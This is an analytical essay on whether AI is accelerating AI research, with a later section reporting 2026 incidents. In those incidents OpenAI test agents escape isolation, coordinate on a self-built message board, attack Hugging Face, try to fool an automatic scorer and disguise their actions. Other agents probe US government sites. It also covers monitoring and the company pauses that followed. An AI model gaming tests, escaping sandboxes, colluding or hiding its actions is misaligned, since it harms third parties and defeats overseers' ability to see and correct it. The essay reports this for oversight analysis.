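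METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because people put so little effort into answering them and partly because a gain in one person's work need not speed up the whole project. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the researcher can truthfully report a twelvefold gain in coding, but the project still takes about 5.4 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. People also give AI jobs that they would never have done by hand. If AI produces twelve charts in the time one used to take, but the researcher needed only two of them, she is not twelve times as productive.

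People can misjudge whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 developers working on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

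That trial is out of date because it used the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that METR (2026) summarised in February, developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The newer data probably understate the benefit, because some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those who ran several agents at once were hard to time. The shift from slower to probably faster fits the later gains at the software company He and colleagues studied. The gap between how fast developers in the first trial felt they were working and how fast they actually worked is still a reason to distrust polls, even if the tools have improved.

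METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a different objection to the earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The article describes this as very unlikely. By the same test, the October polls would imply a company of people working at twelve times normal speed, and one could expect such a company to have more than doubled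 its pace.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's most quoted measure is the amount of code it merges, which by the second quarter of 2026 had risen to eight times its earlier level per engineer per day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the figure, warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimated what the rise implies for research. If the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, all his models give a gain of more than 2 times for each researcher. As a rough illustration, suppose research output rises with the amount of code to the power of one-third. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his assumption about the code may not hold, because AI may write longer code to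 do the same job.

A second measure comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. These results are direct evidence of a skill that AI research needs, but only on a task where the model can measure its success immediately.

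In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of who does the research. It said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work that was.

A rising share does not necessarily mean that Claude has taken over work from people. If staff lead 100 projects, and Claude starts leading 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, its share rises from nothing to 26 per cent while people lead as many as before. Two dates are also too few for a forecast. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent the next February, while a standard S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 92 per cent. In a post quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd's extrapolation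 of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He points out that other methods give similar dates, but if the last tasks are the hardest to hand over, growth in the share could slow well before 100 per cent.

OpenAI describes its progress by the length of the tasks its systems can do. On 6 September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

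OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, High meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, Critical, required fully automated AI research, which could be indicated by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. METR's estimate for Anthropic would fall well short of that speed. These company measures cannot be converted into one another, because a share of work, a length of task and a comparison with an assistant describe different things.

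### Two rejected papers

Independent researchers have tested whether AI can do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected it in both cases. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

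Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. Anthropic's newest internal models are also stronger than those tested. But the results fit METR's finding closely. Anthropic's researchers said AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described early "signs of life". A laboratory could therefore double its pace with agents that would fail if left alone, because a researcher who chooses the question and discards the bad results needs only some of the agents' work to be good.

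This division of labour limits how far the result extends. METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks, and people wrote the specifications. If agents cut the cost of running an experiment to a tenth, the laboratory soon runs most of the experiments its researchers consider worthwhile. Further gains then depend on how quickly people can think of better experiments, unless AI learns to do that too.

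A second limit concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories have also been using far more computing to run their agents. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing to run their models as an ordinary user does. If Anthropic doubled its pace partly by buying more chips for agents, that part of the gain depended on an outside input and would stop when the purchases stopped.

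It would be different if Anthropic ran more agents on the same chips because it had found better ways to run them. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this case with two kinds of algorithm, one that makes training more efficient and one that makes running a model more efficient. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either kind speeds up discoveries of the same kind by 0.6 per cent. Neither kind would accelerate on its own, because each falls 0.4 short of the threshold of 1. Progress can still accelerate by itself if each kind speeds up the other enough that the product of these two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two shortfalls, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a 1 per cent improvement in running speeds up training discoveries by 0.5 per cent, and the same improvement in training speeds up running discoveries by 0.4 per cent, the product is 0.20 and progress accelerates, which an outsider who measured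 only one kind would miss.

### Does this change the 9 against 15?

The July calibration by Cunningham and colleagues compared a rise in research effort of about 9 per cent per index point with the 15 per cent that the loop would need to sustain itself. METR's estimate allows a rough check, in four steps, that does not rely on staff polls.

1. thezvi treats 1.5 points on AECI as about a month's progress, which makes 18 points a year. At the old rate, Anthropic would have gained 18/1.9, or about 9.5.
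2. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 8.5 points, it added 6.8. At 4.5 points for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, that is 1.5 extra doublings.
3. The calibration assumes that each doubling requires twice as much research effort for the next. Just to keep up the old pace after the extra doublings, AI had to multiply research effort by 2^1.5, or about 2.9.
4. The pace also rose. In the calibration, algorithms triple in efficiency each year, which is worth about 7 points. An extra 6.8 points nearly doubles that, so AI had to multiply effort by about 2.9 × 1.95, or 5.6 in all.

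A factor of 5.6 over 18 points equals growth of 10 per cent per point. The same calculation with METR's wider range, keeping the old rate at 9.5 points a year, gives these results.

| Overall acceleration | Points gained in a year | Rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12 | 5% |
| 1.9 times | 18 | 10% |
| 3 times | 28 | 13% |

The main estimate of 10 per cent is close to the original 9 per cent, and all three estimates are below 15. Naam's figures, which implied about 3 per cent per point, therefore seem too low for the past year. The agreement with 9 per cent is partly luck. The calculation assumes that AECI has the same scale as Epoch's index and attributes all of AI's effect to research effort, although part of it may have come from buying more computing. Removing that part would lower the main estimate.

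A higher return to research would change the comparison more. If one doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency, AI would have needed to raise effort by about 7 per cent per point to cause the acceleration METR found, and the loop would sustain itself at about 8 per cent per point. The July conclusion therefore still holds given METR's findings, but by a smaller margin if research is more productive than the calibration assumed. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed would have reduced this uncertainty.

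As with the original calibration, the average may hide a recent rise. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year, so the latest few points probably came with a larger increase in research effort than the first few. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain with the October model as with Mythos 5. The polls are poor evidence of how large the gain is, but the change between two similar polls may be somewhat better evidence of whether it is rising.

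### Who directs the research

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose what their laboratories try to build, and neither company claims that AI sets its research goals. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision. On this evidence, AI directs almost no important research without human involvement. It is unclear how closely people supervise the work, since a count of supervised projects would include any in which someone approved a result after a quick glance.

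There is now little time to correct a fault in one model before the next is built. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment, during which Anthropic probably completed two new models. If one of them had picked up a fault from the model that helped to build it, an outside team working at METR's speed would have reported on it only after its successor was in use. Anthropic's staff can check sooner, but they also have to decide whether to delay the next training run while they check. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify.

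## AI agents that exceeded their instructions, and the pauses that followed

Staff at an AI laboratory can delay the next training run to look for faults, but only if they know there is something to look for. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were its own. The incident is evidence about human direction of AI rather than about AI speeding up its own development, because the agents were not building better AI.

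### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

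| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices around 26 May |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to agents in a run of the cyber test. They decide not to stop the run |
| 5 July | After another alarm, OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents have taken over |
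| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to agents inside its own systems |
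| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the prototype and related models |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI might have taken even longer to connect its agents to the attack if they had not also set off an internal alarm.

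Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator, though no person had given it that job, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

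OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that the models had sought the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the models could produce correct answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer and to reject any obtained by cheating. Many also had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check that the models were trying to evade.

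This is close to Wiener's warning about badly stated goals. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Samuel might have answered that OpenAI had put this behaviour into the prototype by training it to be persistent and to work with other agents. That would partly explain the attack, but it would not help OpenAI foresee it.

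METR's evidence comes only from dates that OpenAI chose. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained short passages in which an agent had disguised what it did. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the general account, which rests on the messages and reasoning of the agents under study.

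The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied four private collections of code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the company found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

### What OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when the staff on duty had traced the activity to a particular test and could have ended it, but judged that the run could continue. They were in a better position than Knight Capital's staff, who could not find the source of their losses.

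On 5 July the responders repaired the weaknesses they had found and revoked the agents' access, but this dealt with only part of the problem. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet know how important the message board was. A day after the tests resumed, agents built another board in a different form. OpenAI had trained the prototype while the first board was in use, which may explain how its agents found a replacement so quickly.

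Agents could also benefit from what earlier agents had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material left behind in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. This feedback loop only helped them get into particular systems, and OpenAI could break it by removing the leftover material.

### Other agents, other delays

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins. They happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so some may have gone undisclosed for three months. A malicious software package made by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

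Over the same summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on American government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) says the company disclosed these incidents on 25 September. Agents found developer keys at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Neither agency reported any harm. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

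The company responded much faster to an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* explains that an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and published a report within five days. It also decided not to train that model further, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

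Close supervision can catch problems earlier still. OpenAI says it was monitoring a few people's use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods when it noticed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It paused access, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

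In these cases, the delay seems to have depended mostly on whether anybody was watching the agents. However, this sample includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had contacted four Australian government bodies by 26 September. OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. The Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case OpenAI has found. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

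### What the companies paused

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never paused any AI development over safety before. Anthropic described narrower pauses of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated 31 August.

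| Work affected | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From about 25 September to 1 October |
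| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. For example, OpenAI continued smaller training runs while it held back its largest one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total.

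It does give a figure for monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model use being monitored. If the number of chips is fixed, work that took 100 units of computing now takes 120, so the company can do about a sixth less of it. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about two months, compared with two weeks for the pause. The comparison applies only to monitored work, but it suggests that permanent supervision may slow work more than an occasional stop. Critch and Christiano's disagreement depended partly on this point.

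OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued because the staff on duty saw no need to stop it. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, so intervening after an hour might have prevented most of what followed, provided the monitoring system had detected the board.

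OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development and told the White House about the delay. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached that level but considered its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation based on the July test. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none.

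That result did not carry over reliably to the next version. According to Bloomberg (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. By then OpenAI had paused training for the second time, after the incident of 20 September.

When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, this will last until the company considers its safeguards adequate. After July, OpenAI had left a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and its own testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier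 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and outsiders could not judge that decision until 23 October, when the public learned that training had resumed.

### Whether companies can keep pausing

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning resembles Critch's argument about competition. The company still halted some work in August, so it was still willing to make limited pauses, but nobody outside it could rely on it to stop when doing so was expensive.

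The pauses so far have been too short to show whether a company could pause for long without falling far behind its competitors. At 1.5 index points a month, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, a company would lose less than one point of progress in a two-week pause and nine points in a six-month pause. Anthropic kept training new models while OpenAI was stopping and restarting its own work.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies share the burden by admitting outside evaluators, coordinating their pace of development, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can coordinate its pace only if its rivals take part.

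Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model. His example shows that a company can sometimes hold back a product without an agreement, but not what happens when the delay threatens its position. President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, although he had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers.

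On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Better controls might have led OpenAI to act on its June alarm, but a company that paused could still lose customers to one that didn't.

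A stronger measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in Congress in July. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI already had that ability in July. A rule about when a company must investigate an alarm, or stop until it has, would have addressed the failure more directly.

By mid-November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a slower pace, but their companies were still competing hard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut and said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

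### Losing sight and regaining control

The July attack can be read as either worrying or reassuring. For nine days OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had to stop them on its own systems. Yet once OpenAI identified its agents, it ended the tests the same day and shut down nearly all of the models involved within another three days. By the definition used for the other cases, people had not lost direction of the process, since they could still stop it, but they were temporarily unable to correct it because they did not know what it was doing.

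METR found that the agents put their effort into passing a test, so the ease of the shutdown shows little about how hard it would be to stop agents that were trying to keep running. Human intervention may also be only part of the reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity then declined.

The nine-day delay is therefore the stronger evidence. It is worrying, but better monitoring could shorten such delays. The disruption caused by a pause may be harder to reduce. OpenAI's pause in September lasted about a week and covered training as well as its staff's use of its most capable models. Pauses will interrupt more of a laboratory's work as its agents do more of it.
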